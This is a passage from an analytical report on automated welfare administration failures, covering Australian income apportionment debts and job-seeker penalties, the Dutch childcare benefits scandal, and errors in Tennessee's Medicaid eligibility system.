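Senator Rex Patrick questioned the method in October 2020, and in February 2021 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal sent two debts back for recalculation. The agencies asked several lawyers for advice and got conflicting answers. By early 2023 Services Australia had paused about 13,000 requests for review and had identified another 87,000 potential debts that might be wrong.

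People had been complaining to the Ombudsman about these delays since March 2021. For nearly two years, Services Australia dealt with the Ombudsman's inquiries without mentioning the legal problem behind the delays.

Anderson accepted that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the law, but criticised how long they took to settle their position. Anderson also objected to an instruction that staff recalculate an old debt only if the person asked, which few people would know to do. Services Australia had referred some people for prosecution over such debts and had not given the prosecutors all of its legal advice.

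The Department of Social Services later traced the practice back to at least 1991, but could not determine when or why it began. According to Klapdor, the department estimated that apportionment could affect 5.3 million debts, held by 2.9 million people and worth A$4.3 billion. That sum is the full value of the debts, and nobody knows how much of it was wrong.

Services Australia tried to find out in August 2023 by checking 1,000 potential debts from the ten years before 2020. Its internal emails, which Right to Know (2023) published after a freedom of information request, give interim results up to 20 September. Of the 806 cases that involved wages, staff had used apportionment in 635, or 79%. Only 60 files held enough evidence for a recalculation. Staff had finished 53 of these:

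| Result of recalculation | Debts | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Debt went down | 27 | A$851 |
| Debt went up | 23 | A$707 |
| No change | 3 | – |

On these figures, apportionment overcharged people only slightly more often than it undercharged them. But 53 is a small number, and people with complete records may not be typical. In 39 of the 53 cases, staff counted wages in the fortnight the employer paid them, not the fortnight the person earned them, so they were mostly comparing one approximation with another. Overcharging exceeded undercharging by a wider margin in a separate group of 190 debts already under formal review or linked to prosecutions, where 115 debts went down and 70 went up.

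The work was slow and easy to get wrong. Recalculations in the first sample took more than four hours on average, and the longest took 16. Checkers rejected one result that had increased a debt by A$25,779.

### The Chaplin case

The agencies still needed a lawful method for cases in which nobody could show which days a person had worked. The test case was *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) in the High Court of Australia. Matthew Chaplin received youth allowance in 2014–15 while working casual shifts at a grocery store, and reported his pay after tax instead of before. His weekly payslips showed his total hours but not which days he had worked. The department demanded A$911.98, which the tribunal eventually reduced to A$806.16.

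Chaplin argued that the department could not count wages unless it could establish when he had earned them. That interpretation would have eliminated a great many debts. The Full Federal Court ruled against him in July 2025, with one of the three judges dissenting, according to his submissions to the High Court of Australia (2026). In June 2026 the High Court unanimously dismissed his appeal. If officials know that a person received wages but can't tell when the person earned them, they must count the wages in the fortnight the person received them.

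So the department won, but the court's method differed from the one the department had used for thirty years. In the 28-day example, if the employer paid the A$1,400 on day 24, the court's method would count none of it in the first fortnight and all of it in the second. The total benefit would be A$450, compared with A$300 under apportionment.

### Parliament changes the past

Parliament changed the law before the High Court ruled. In December 2025 it passed the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, which covers wages earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020. Under the Act, no past decision is invalid, or ever was, merely because staff apportioned someone's wages. The Act does not validate Robodebt's averaging.

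It also sets the order in which officials try methods when making new decisions about those years. They count wages in the fortnight when the person earned them, if they can tell which one it was. Otherwise, they apportion the wages if they know what period the payslip covers. As a last resort, they count the wages in the fortnight when the person received them, which was the High Court's answer. Chaplin's payslips covered known weeks, so an official deciding his case afresh would presumably have to apportion his wages.

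People with affected debts from 20 September 2003 onwards can apply until 29 January 2027 for a payment of up to A$600 per debt. The government had paused recovery for about 100,000 people but is now collecting again. Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment* announced that letters about restarting repayments would go out from June 2026. The agency says the debts "are now valid", but also that apportionment "was not consistent with social security law at the time".

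In the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, the government called the practice a "genuine misinterpretation of the law" and said it had spared recipients unreasonable paperwork. The median affected debt was A$330, and the average debt was 19 years old.

These are good reasons not to recalculate everything. At the sample's average of more than four hours each, 5.3 million recalculations would take roughly 23 million hours, and most files lack the necessary evidence. But these reasons are weaker grounds for declaring the debts valid. The government could have cancelled the debts it was unable to recalculate, as it cancelled Robodebts without working out who had been overpaid. That would have cost more and benefited some people who did owe money.

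The Act fixes the problem for the agency by securing its past decisions and giving officials a rule they can apply. But people whom apportionment overcharged were entitled to a calculation under the law of the time, did not get one, and have now lost most of the legal basis for complaining. The A$600 is more than the median debt but less than the average overcharge in the first sample. Debts from before September 2003 don't qualify for it, although the Act validates apportionment back to 1991.

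The order of methods suggests that a person whose file shows the days worked could still get an accurate figure on review. The Act also preserves claims based on general legal rights outside the benefit statutes, but people have to bring them in the Federal Court or the High Court, which hardly anyone will do over A$330.

Unlike the department, Parliament has the authority to change the law in this way. But an agency that can expect Parliament to validate its mistakes has less reason to look for them in future.

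### From "must" to "may"

Australian job-seekers on benefits must meet what the government calls mutual obligations, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules run largely by software, has penalised people who fail to meet them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework. Private employment firms record most of the failures, and each failure without a valid reason earns a demerit.

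A person with five demerits enters the "penalty zone" if Services Australia judges them capable of meeting their obligations. There, the person loses one week's benefit for the first failure and two weeks' benefit for the second. After the third, the person loses the benefit, has to apply again and gets nothing for four weeks.

Before April 2022, an official who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse had to impose the penalty. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may" in the relevant section, so officials had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even when a person had no excuse. The government gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

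The software kept applying the old rule. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure, and the system immediately cancelled the payment. Officials did not consider the extra question, and the system gave them no point at which to do so. As in Amato's case under Robodebt, a human took part in every decision without applying the legal test.

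### How two agencies missed one word

DEWR had itself asked for the amendment, but believed the new wording only reflected existing practice. Its policy team assumed the department's lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later told the Ombudsman that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

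Services Australia nearly caught the problem. When it saw a draft of the bill in April 2021, it asked what removing "must" would change and called a discussion "critically important". After a meeting four days later, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not to change them. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

Later checks had little chance of finding the error. DEWR tested the software against its business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone tested it against the law. Staff at Services Australia looked for decisions the legislation did not support, but they too assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

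The system also had at least five ordinary bugs. Two kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long, and fixing those two caused a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties. DEWR's own technical and assurance staff found several of these bugs but not the missing discretion, which outside lawyers noticed in September 2023 while advising on something else.

That was two months after the Royal Commission reported on Robodebt. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. It made no public announcement and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman considered the March draft reason enough to stop, and thought that by waiting DEWR had left job-seekers to bear the risk.

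The 2022 Act also required the head of DEWR to issue protections for people who use digital employment services, covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias. More than three years later, DEWR had not issued them. It had postponed the work after the Royal Commission so that the protections would fit a government-wide policy on automated decisions.

### Who lost payments

Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the error led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of people using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

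A lawful process would have cancelled some of these payments anyway. Nobody can say how many, because no one made the decisions.

By 1 December 2025 the government had paid 604 people a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman judged DEWR's approach unfair because people claiming further losses had to find old records to prove them, even though the agencies had made the mistake.

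The number of people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled may be much larger than 964. Those 964 people lost payments under one section of the law, and the Ombudsman noted concerns about another, which allows cancellation when someone fails to reconnect with employment services within four weeks. The second report cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of people illegally cut off at more than 300,000, but the Ombudsman did not investigate those cases.

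### A review with invented references

DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the computer system followed the framework's policy and business rules. Deloitte finished in June 2025 and could not give assurance about the system's decisions. It found that the software had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the intent of the legislation. Repeated changes to the system had harmed job-seekers in ways nobody had anticipated. When the review came out that August, the welfare council ACOSS called for an immediate end to the framework.

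Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the Amato case. In October, Deloitte produced a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The firm agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, which was about A$440,000 in total. DEWR said that the findings and recommendations had not changed.

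The main findings are probably right, since the Ombudsman reached similar conclusions from other evidence and DEWR accepted them. But DEWR had commissioned the review to find out whether it could trust an automated system, and readers of the first version could not tell which references anyone had checked.

### The penalties return

In its December 2025 budget update, the government announced A$44 million to repair the framework. The Point (2026), a news site, reported that most of this would fund human decision-makers to consider each person's circumstances.

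The head of DEWR promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* to restart each penalty only when satisfied that the processes and software would follow the law. On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work.

Five advocacy organisations on DEWR's reference group for the framework objected that the department had not answered their questions. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the restarted rules in a single year before the pause, and that the system can again cancel payments without human oversight. DEWR expects to bring back the penalties for persistent failures, including the cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful, in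 early 2027.

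## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: full repayment for small errors

The software in the last Australian case left out a discretion that Parliament had written into the law. In the Netherlands, ministers deliberately kept a general hardship clause out of the childcare benefit law itself, so that officials could process claims mechanically. The tax authority then spent years reclaiming whole years of benefit from parents who had made small errors, and the highest court for such disputes approved the practice. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

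Officials and judges were already applying the rule that turned small errors into huge debts before the tax authority's risk model existed. The model helped decide whose claims officials examined, and it scored applicants partly on whether they were Dutch citizens. Because of the model, many accounts treat the scandal as one about an algorithm.

### A small gap and a large debt

Since 2005, the Dutch government has paid part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. It covers a third of the costs for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the risk model.

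The tax authority's benefits office, Toeslagen, pays the benefit in advance, based on the parents' estimate of their income. It later calculates what they were entitled to and reclaims any excess. By then the parents have normally spent the money on childcare.

Suppose care costs €10,000 for the year and the benefit covers 80%. The parent receives €8,000 and must contribute the other €2,000, but can prove paying only €1,500 of it. The proven costs are therefore €9,500.

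| | Proportionate rule | All-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that count towards the benefit | €9,500 | €0 |
| Benefit for the year | €7,600 | €0 |
| Repayment | €400 | €8,000 |

The parent repays twenty times as much under the all-or-nothing rule. If the parent really failed to pay the missing €500, they also owe that to the nursery.

The government later used a similar example, with a 90% benefit and the same €500 gap. Under the old approach, the parent ended up with total debts of €9,500, according to a government letter published by Officiële bekendmakingen. Under the proportionate method set out in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2019), the same parent would repay €450 and owe the childcare provider €500.

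Real cases could be harsher than either example. An early 2018 ruling held that a parent who had not paid €190 of a €17,062 bill, about 1.1%, was entitled to nothing, according to an official note published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. The courts overlooked rounding differences, such as €48 on a bill of €5,800. A parent could also lose the entire benefit over a missing signature on the childcare contract.

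### Two laws and a missing clause

The rule drew on two laws. The Childcare Act bases the benefit on the hours of care and a set rate, and requires a signed agreement. Parents must pay the costs in full and on time, and be able to prove they did. Toeslagen decided that parents who broke any of these conditions were entitled to nothing for the year, however small the error.

The second law, the General Income-Dependent Schemes Act, covers repayments. Under Article 26, if a revised calculation shows an overpayment, the recipient owes all of it. Toeslagen concluded that it could not reduce the debt.

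Essers (2021) points out in *De menselijke maat en 'Ongekend onrecht'* that Article 26 makes people repay the full sum the office reclaims but leaves open how large that sum should be. The article alone therefore does not turn a €500 gap into an €8,000 debt.

A hardship clause might have let Toeslagen make exceptions. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, recommended one for unforeseen or distressing cases. The cabinet refused, according to *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the 2020 report of the first parliamentary inquiry into the scandal (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag). The cabinet argued that Toeslagen had so many payments to make that it would have to work like a machine, and exceptions would be sand in the gears. Parliament considered adding the clause but passed the law without it. Bovens and Zouridis had recommended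 hardship clauses for this kind of agency in 2002.

Essers doubts that the clause would have helped. Such clauses apply to situations that legislators did not foresee, and Toeslagen believed that legislators had wanted the all-or-nothing rule. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who headed the Council of State's judicial division, thought that officials and judges could have used one to protect parents. Parliament added a clause for childcare benefit in 2020.

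Whether the law required the rule is still disputed. The 2020 inquiry concluded that the rule did not follow directly from the statute or the parliamentary debates, and that Toeslagen had chosen it. But the inquiry also blamed legislators for passing a rigid law with too little room for individual circumstances. Essers notes that these two criticisms are in tension.

The law professor S.E. Zijlstra argued in a paper for the inquiry that Toeslagen had almost no legal room to be more lenient. Zijlstra based this on the Council of State's earlier rulings, so the paper is good evidence that officials were following the courts, but weaker evidence that the statute left the courts no choice. Van Ettekoven did defend the strict reading from the statute's text, summing up Article 26 as "No Mercy".

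Essers has the better argument on Article 26, because a duty to pay an amount in full does not determine what the amount is. The Childcare Act is less clear, since it did require parents to pay their share. But Toeslagen could have enforced that requirement by leaving the unpaid costs out of the calculation, as it later did, instead of cancelling the whole benefit. Legislators could have settled the question at any time. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second parliamentary inquiry, criticised them for leaving the meaning of Article 26 unclear.

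### The court that approved the rule

The judicial division of the Council of State is the highest court for disputes over childcare benefit, and from 2011 it accepted the all-or-nothing rule. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes how the Council consistently overruled lower courts that chose a milder reading. Toeslagen could then cite the Council's rulings in support of its practice.

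Parents won some cases. In April 2019 the Council ordered Toeslagen to pay a parent's benefit for 2013 and 2014, after the office had refused a whole year's benefit over a €115 payment gap, according to the tax publisher Nextens. But the rule stayed in place for another six months.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the rule of full repayment in two rulings, one for each of the two laws. In the first, it allowed Toeslagen to set a parent's entitlement in proportion to the costs the parent had actually paid. In the second, it found that Article 26 did not require the office to reclaim the full amount.

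The second ruling, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) published with a commentary, concerned a mother of five on a minimum income. In 2010 a childminding agency received €34,566 in benefit on her behalf, but hardly any childcare took place. A criminal court later convicted two people from the agency of offences involving false applications, including hers.

Toeslagen had cut her benefit to zero in August 2011 because she had not answered its requests for information about her costs. It demanded the whole €34,566 from her and took until March 2017 to reject her objection. It could not pursue the two people from the agency because the rule that made third parties liable did not apply to benefit for 2010.

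The Council decided that Toeslagen should have weighed the effect on her and considered reducing or cancelling the debt. General administrative law required this because it forbids decisions whose harm is out of proportion to their purpose. The Council gave Toeslagen 26 weeks to decide again. That December the government adopted proportionate calculation, effective from the day of the rulings.

The Council apologised in its own review, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (Raad van State, 2021). It admitted that it could and should have changed course earlier and had failed to give parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect. Its judges had wanted to treat everyone alike, but the uniform rule left no room for a proportionate result when a parent's error was small. From about 2015 they began to scrutinise government decisions more closely in other fields, such as housing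 fines and gas extraction, but not in childcare benefit.

The Council still considered the strict rule suitable for parents who could not account for any of their costs, but that seems too simple given its own ruling. The mother of five had not accounted for her costs, and nobody disputed that her entitlement was zero, yet the Council found it disproportionate to make her repay everything.

The Dutch rule is therefore a hard case for the test of whether software gives a result that no acceptable reading of the law would give. Until October 2019, the highest court accepted Toeslagen's reading. That month, the court changed its interpretation, although the relevant law stayed the same. Anyone who checked the office's software against the case law before then would have found no error.

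### How the risk model chose files

Toeslagen introduced its risk classification model in 2013 to pick out applications and renewals that were likely to contain mistakes. The model's developers compared past applications that officials had classified as correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher the model scored it.

The model used several dozen weighted risk factors. An application received points for each factor whose criteria it met, and the total was its risk score. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. The model also had a self-learning element that could adjust its workings without a programmer writing each change.

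The official who received a file could not see why it had scored highly. Meanwhile, Toeslagen suspended the parent's payments and asked for more evidence. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer.

One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The legal test for the benefit requires lawful residence, not citizenship. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, because a model that gives more points to people who are not Dutch is scoring them by nationality, even if it does not distinguish between Moroccans and Germans.

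Bouwmeester writes that the model treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. This differs from the test Amnesty describes, under which a person with Dutch and Turkish nationality would count as a Dutch citizen. Amnesty's account is more precise and comes from a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, but it does not show how much weight the model gave to citizenship or how many parents the model selected on that basis.

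Officials themselves also searched for people by nationality. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Removing citizenship from the model would not have prevented these searches or this language.

### Intent or gross negligence

A parent who could not repay a debt at once would normally ask to pay in instalments, but Toeslagen refused this to anyone it had labelled "intent or gross negligence" (in Dutch, *opzet/grove schuld*). The parent in the example would pay about €333 a month if allowed to spread the €8,000 over two years, but with the label would owe the whole sum immediately.

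Toeslagen used fixed amounts to assign the label, although its name suggests that someone had looked at what the parent knew or intended. According to Amnesty, parents whom officials had flagged as fraudsters also got this label by default if they had received more than €10,000 in benefit in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. The office used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. In a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021), a member of the lower house cited a new report that officials had assigned the label on their own initiative to clear backlogs.

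Both thresholds worked against poorer families, who received a larger benefit and so had more to repay. The €3,000 threshold also compounded the effect of the all-or-nothing rule. In the example, that rule raises the debt from a proportionate €400, far below the threshold, to €8,000, far above it. Toeslagen could therefore create a large debt from a small gap and then treat the size of the debt as evidence of bad faith, much as Robodebt officials took a debt to mean that the person had broken a duty to report income.

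Between 25,000 and 30,000 parents received the label, and in 94% of cases it was unjustified by later standards, according to figures from the 2020 inquiry that Essers cites. That implies roughly 23,500 to 28,200 parents were wrongly labelled, and Bouwmeester's estimate of 26,000 is near the middle of that range.

Debt collectors at the national debt collection centre also misunderstood a checkbox called "1x1", according to *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe. The system ticked the box by default on certain files before anyone had assessed them. A tick meant that the file needed a closer look, but the debt collectors had been misinformed and believed it marked proven fraud, so they refused the people concerned personal payment plans.

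Enbergs and colleagues applied a method from safety engineering in which analysts look for accidents caused by interactions between parts of a system. For example, the software recorded the checkbox as designed, and the collectors applied the correct policy for proven fraud, but the two groups of staff gave the same tick different meanings.

The second example is a feedback loop between the tax authority's monitoring list and its risk models. The list named people the authority suspected of fraud or gross negligence. If a risk model flagged anything about someone on the list, an official personally checked the case. Until 2019, the authority also used data from the list to train and test its risk models. The extra checks made officials more likely to find an error, or think they had found one, and suspicion recorded on the list could then influence future scores. People stayed on the list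 for 4.8 years on average.

Several divisions could also add and change risk signals in a central database, each following its own procedures. A caseworker could not tell who had entered a signal or what anyone had done about it.

The analysis is brief and takes its facts largely from a report by the consulting firm PwC, so it adds little new evidence about how many people each fault harmed. But it explains how a provisional suspicion of fraud could come to be treated as settled without anyone deciding that the person had committed it.

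### What the model did and did not do

The model influenced whether an official looked at the file. It did not calculate the €8,000 in the example or determine that a €500 gap should cancel the benefit. Toeslagen approved low-scoring applications without a manual check, so two parents with the same gap could be treated very differently.

The dates also suggest that the model did not cause the scandal. Two years before Toeslagen adopted it, the agency demanded €34,566 from the mother of five, and the Council of State was already accepting the all-or-nothing rule. Officials would still have ruined some families without the model. Under the proportionate rule, most of the debts would have been much smaller, though the model would still have discriminated and cut off people's payments during checks. Essers likewise considers the all-or-nothing rule the main cause of the parents' financial ruin.

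A high score from the risk-detection algorithm only led to a check. Officials flagged parents as fraudsters, and Toeslagen used thresholds to add the label of intent or gross negligence. People chose those thresholds, which were crude enough for a computer to apply. Some research gives the algorithm too large a role. Bouwmeester's introduction, for example, refers to a risk-detection algorithm that wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds.

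Bouwmeester also dates the discovery of an "institutionally prejudiced" algorithm to November 2019. *Omzien in verwondering*, published that month by a government-appointed committee, the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, did find institutional bias, but in how officials had treated a group of parents. In 2014, Toeslagen had stopped the benefits of more than 230 families and left them to prove their entitlement without telling them what evidence it wanted. Officials called this group method the "80/20" approach and accepted that it would also catch honest parents.

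Amnesty's report covers what it calls a small but important part of the scandal, and does not attribute all the harm to the model. The 2020 inquiry did not investigate nationality in risk profiles because parliament had left the subject out of its instructions, so its lack of findings about the model is not evidence that the model was harmless.

### Why it went on for so long

Bouwmeester's study is more convincing on its main subject, how parliament and the courts failed to control the government. In 2013 a Bulgarian gang's large-scale benefit fraud caused a political uproar. The government proposed a tougher law, and most members of parliament who spoke wanted it tougher still, although the responsible minister had warned that innocent people might suffer. The Council of State warned that the bill would weaken people's legal protection and was moving too fast for proper scrutiny. Both chambers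 passed the bill unanimously within six months of the debate on the fraud.

Toeslagen also had a financial incentive to reclaim as much as possible, because it had to show that its new fraud controls recovered enough money to pay for themselves. Under the all-or-nothing rule, checking a parent with a €500 gap brought in €8,000 instead of €400.

In August 2013, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, warned that requiring full repayment was a heavy punishment for parents who had not known they were doing anything wrong. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of benefit recipients in 2013, 2015 and 2017. For a long time, only a few members of parliament pursued the issue. Ministers answered their questions late or incompletely, often withholding documents on the grounds that they contained officials' personal opinions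 on policy.

Parents' debts kept growing while Toeslagen, the courts and parliament each had a reason to leave the problem to someone else. Toeslagen was following the highest court's interpretation. Van Ettekoven said the court had delayed partly because neither the government nor parliament had intervened, even after the Ombudsman's 2017 report. Parliament lacked full information about what was happening to parents.

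The 2020 inquiry questioned ministers and senior officials under oath and found that the tax authority, the legislature and the administrative courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after the report came out.

Parliament then set up a broader inquiry into fraud policy across the benefits system. The Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service held 40 public hearings and published its report in February 2024. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") concluded that the state had stopped distinguishing fraud from ordinary mistakes. Unlike the first inquiry, it also covered data and risk profiling, and it found violations of the rights to privacy and equal treatment.

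Van Nispen's committee recommended abolishing the system of advance benefits, giving people a right to personal contact with the government, and moving the Council of State's judicial division into the ordinary judiciary. It warned that the underlying problems remained and that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

### Who received compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud, and more to those with larger losses. It published the decree for the fixed payment with its formal reply to the first inquiry, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (Rijksoverheid, 2021). Amnesty International objected that the fixed sum did not reflect individual circumstances or provide redress for discrimination.

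Ministers had expected a few thousand victims. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, and the total later passed 68,000. About 44,000 have received compensation. An estimated 26,000 were wrongly labelled as fraudsters, but the compensation scheme also covered parents whom Toeslagen had harmed in other ways, which partly explains the higher number.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 parents had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, their compensation would come to at least €600 million. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the scheme and on internal emails and memos.

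The dispute is about "stop letters", in which Toeslagen told parents that it would end their benefit. The government counted parents as victims of bias if Toeslagen had stopped their payments without sending a letter, because they had no chance to respond. Officials running the compensation scheme warned from the start that many of these parents had received letters. Toeslagen had records of the letters, and in early 2026 government auditors concluded that the records were accurate. NRC's sources said that successive junior ministers had known about the records but stopped officials from using them, for fear of seeming to treat parents unfairly again.

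The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It replied that nobody could know how many parents had wrongly received money unless every file was reassessed. It said people had widely assumed at the start that the letter records were incomplete, so the government had decided to believe parents who said they had received no letters.

The ministry has a point about the number, which comes from insiders rather than a review of individual cases. A stop letter also shows only that a parent had a chance to respond, not that Toeslagen then demanded a fair amount. But the government could have checked parents' claims against the records it held. The compensation scheme accepted their accounts without doing so, although Toeslagen had once assumed that parents were wrong unless they could prove otherwise.

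## Tennessee's Medicaid system: eligibility categories the software did not check

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covered about 1.7 million people in April 2023. Since 2019 the state has used a computer system, the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), to decide who may stay enrolled, often without any human involvement. TEDS often lacked the data it needed to identify people who were entitled to coverage, especially disabled people. Hardly anyone disputed who was entitled, whereas in Australia and the Netherlands people argued for years about what the law required.

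In March 2020 a group of enrollees sued TennCare's director, Stephen Smith. The public radio station WKMS (2024) reported that there were 35 of them, including children. After a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled largely in their favour in August 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's 116-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the case, A.M.C. v. Smith, describes individual families' dealings with the system letter by letter.

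Tennesseans can qualify for Medicaid through more than forty categories. Someone who stops qualifying in one may still qualify in another, such as a young man who becomes too old for children's coverage but has a disability. Federal law therefore requires a state to consider every category before it ends a person's coverage. The Network for Public Health Law lists TennCare's failure to do so among the breaches of federal law in the case. Crenshaw instead treated whether TennCare had considered every category as a question of fact. He found that it had not, and ruled that failing to consider the disability-related categories violated the Americans with Disabilities Act.

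### Disabled Adult Child and "Pickle"

Supplemental Security Income, or SSI, is a federal cash benefit for people with little money who are elderly, blind or disabled. Tennesseans who receive it get TennCare automatically. Some later lose SSI because they start to receive Social Security, a separate federal benefit for retired and disabled workers and their families, or because their Social Security goes up. Several Medicaid categories exist so that these people don't lose their health coverage. In each, the state ignores some or all of the person's Social Security when it calculates income.

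The Disabled Adult Child category covers people who became disabled before age 22 and lost SSI because of Social Security benefits based on a parent's work. They can receive those benefits once the parent retires or dies. The state does not count any of their Social Security when deciding whether they qualify for Medicaid.

The "Pickle" category, named after the congressman who sponsored it, covers people who once received SSI and Social Security in the same month and have since lost SSI. When counting their income, the state ignores only the Social Security cost-of-living increases since they lost SSI.

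Suppose a disabled woman receives $1,400 a month in Social Security because her father has died. The income limit is $800, and $200 of her benefit comes from later cost-of-living increases.

| | Disabled Adult Child | Pickle |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security benefit | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Amount ignored | $1,400 | $200 |
| Income counted | $0 | $1,200 |
| Income limit | $800 | $800 |
| Result | Qualifies | $400 over the limit |

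She meets the conditions for the Disabled Adult Child category, so she is entitled to coverage. If the software considers her only under the Pickle category, it cuts her off. The Pickle calculation is correct, so the error is hard to spot for anyone who checks only the arithmetic.

### How TEDS lost track of people

Tennessee began procuring TEDS in 2012 but did not have it ready when new federal eligibility rules took effect in January 2014. Deloitte, which also builds eligibility systems for other states, designed TEDS and still maintains it. Kimberly Hagan, TennCare's director of member services, had the final say over the design. TennCare moved people's records into TEDS in batches from January 2019 and launched the system statewide that May.

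TEDS uses business rules to test each person against the categories in a set order. It needed a particular indicator in a person's data to recognise them as a Disabled Adult Child. TennCare did not load these indicators properly until April 2023, and a category for disabled widows and widowers had the same problem. Workers could look for the indicators elsewhere in the data but did not do so consistently. For several months after the launch, TEDS also failed to load some of the data that should have prompted a check for Pickle eligibility.

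Eligibility legally depends on when the person became disabled and why they lost SSI, but the coded rule depended in practice on whether the indicator had loaded. Even if Deloitte had written every business rule correctly, TEDS would still have cut off people entitled to coverage. An audit like Escher and Banovic's in Pennsylvania, which entered complete details for invented households, could easily miss this kind of fault.

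Some people lost coverage even though they were still receiving SSI. Carlissa Caudill, who had advanced lung disease and a crushed hip, was one of them. In 2019 TennCare told her she did not belong to any group it covered and sent her a questionnaire to see whether she might still qualify. None of the questions was about SSI. She went two months without coverage and avoided treatment because she could not pay for it.

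In 2020 TennCare began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person had lost SSI before it relied on that information. TennCare did not add questions about past SSI to its forms until September 2023.

### Hill, Vaughn and the Davis family

Michael Hill qualified for Medicaid as a Disabled Adult Child. When TennCare moved his record into TEDS on 19 January 2019, the system put him in the Pickle category instead, counted too much of his income and found him over the limit. In May TennCare wrote that his coverage would end because he earned too much for "the kind of TennCare Medicaid" he could get, without naming the kind. His sister, Kimberly Noe, could not understand the letter because his income had not changed.

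Noe appealed within five days. In June the Tennessee Justice Center, a legal aid group that later helped bring the lawsuit, sent TennCare information showing which category Hill belonged in. In July TennCare promised a hearing without giving a date, then cancelled his coverage in September while the appeal was still open. It restored the coverage in October after the lawyers called. It did not review his Social Security information and put him in the right category until 21 April 2020.

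Kerry Vaughn's record went into TEDS on the same day as Hill's, and the system made the same mistake. She appealed before her coverage was due to end, so she was entitled to keep it. But when she tried to book a ride to her doctor, the transport company's records showed that she had no coverage. TennCare promised her a hearing too, but then left her appeal open for about nine more months. It corrected her category on the same day as Hill's, about a month after the lawsuit began.

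One of the old computer systems had given DiJuana Davis and her five children the same case number as another family, and TennCare merged the two families' records when it moved them in April 2019. It then sent the Davises' letters to the wrong address. When nobody answered its requests for information, TEDS ended coverage for all six of them on 26 August.

Davis found out three days later, when she called TennCare. The call centre told her that her only option was to reapply, although she could have appealed. She had to cancel an upcoming surgery that TennCare had already approved. By the time TennCare restored her coverage in October, she was pregnant and could no longer have the operation. Crenshaw found that the surgery would have prevented significant complications she suffered in the pregnancy.

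TennCare could not tell which other people it had put in the wrong household. It relied on them to appeal or reapply, so its errors were most likely to go uncorrected for families who never learned that their coverage had ended.

### Letters built from if-then statements

TEDS also produces TennCare's letters by adding standard sentences to a template when certain conditions are true. If the result is "Denied for Health Coverage", for instance, TEDS inserts a passage saying that TennCare has used the facts it has to review the person for its coverage groups. Every decision letter also includes the words "we looked at you for different kinds of coverage."

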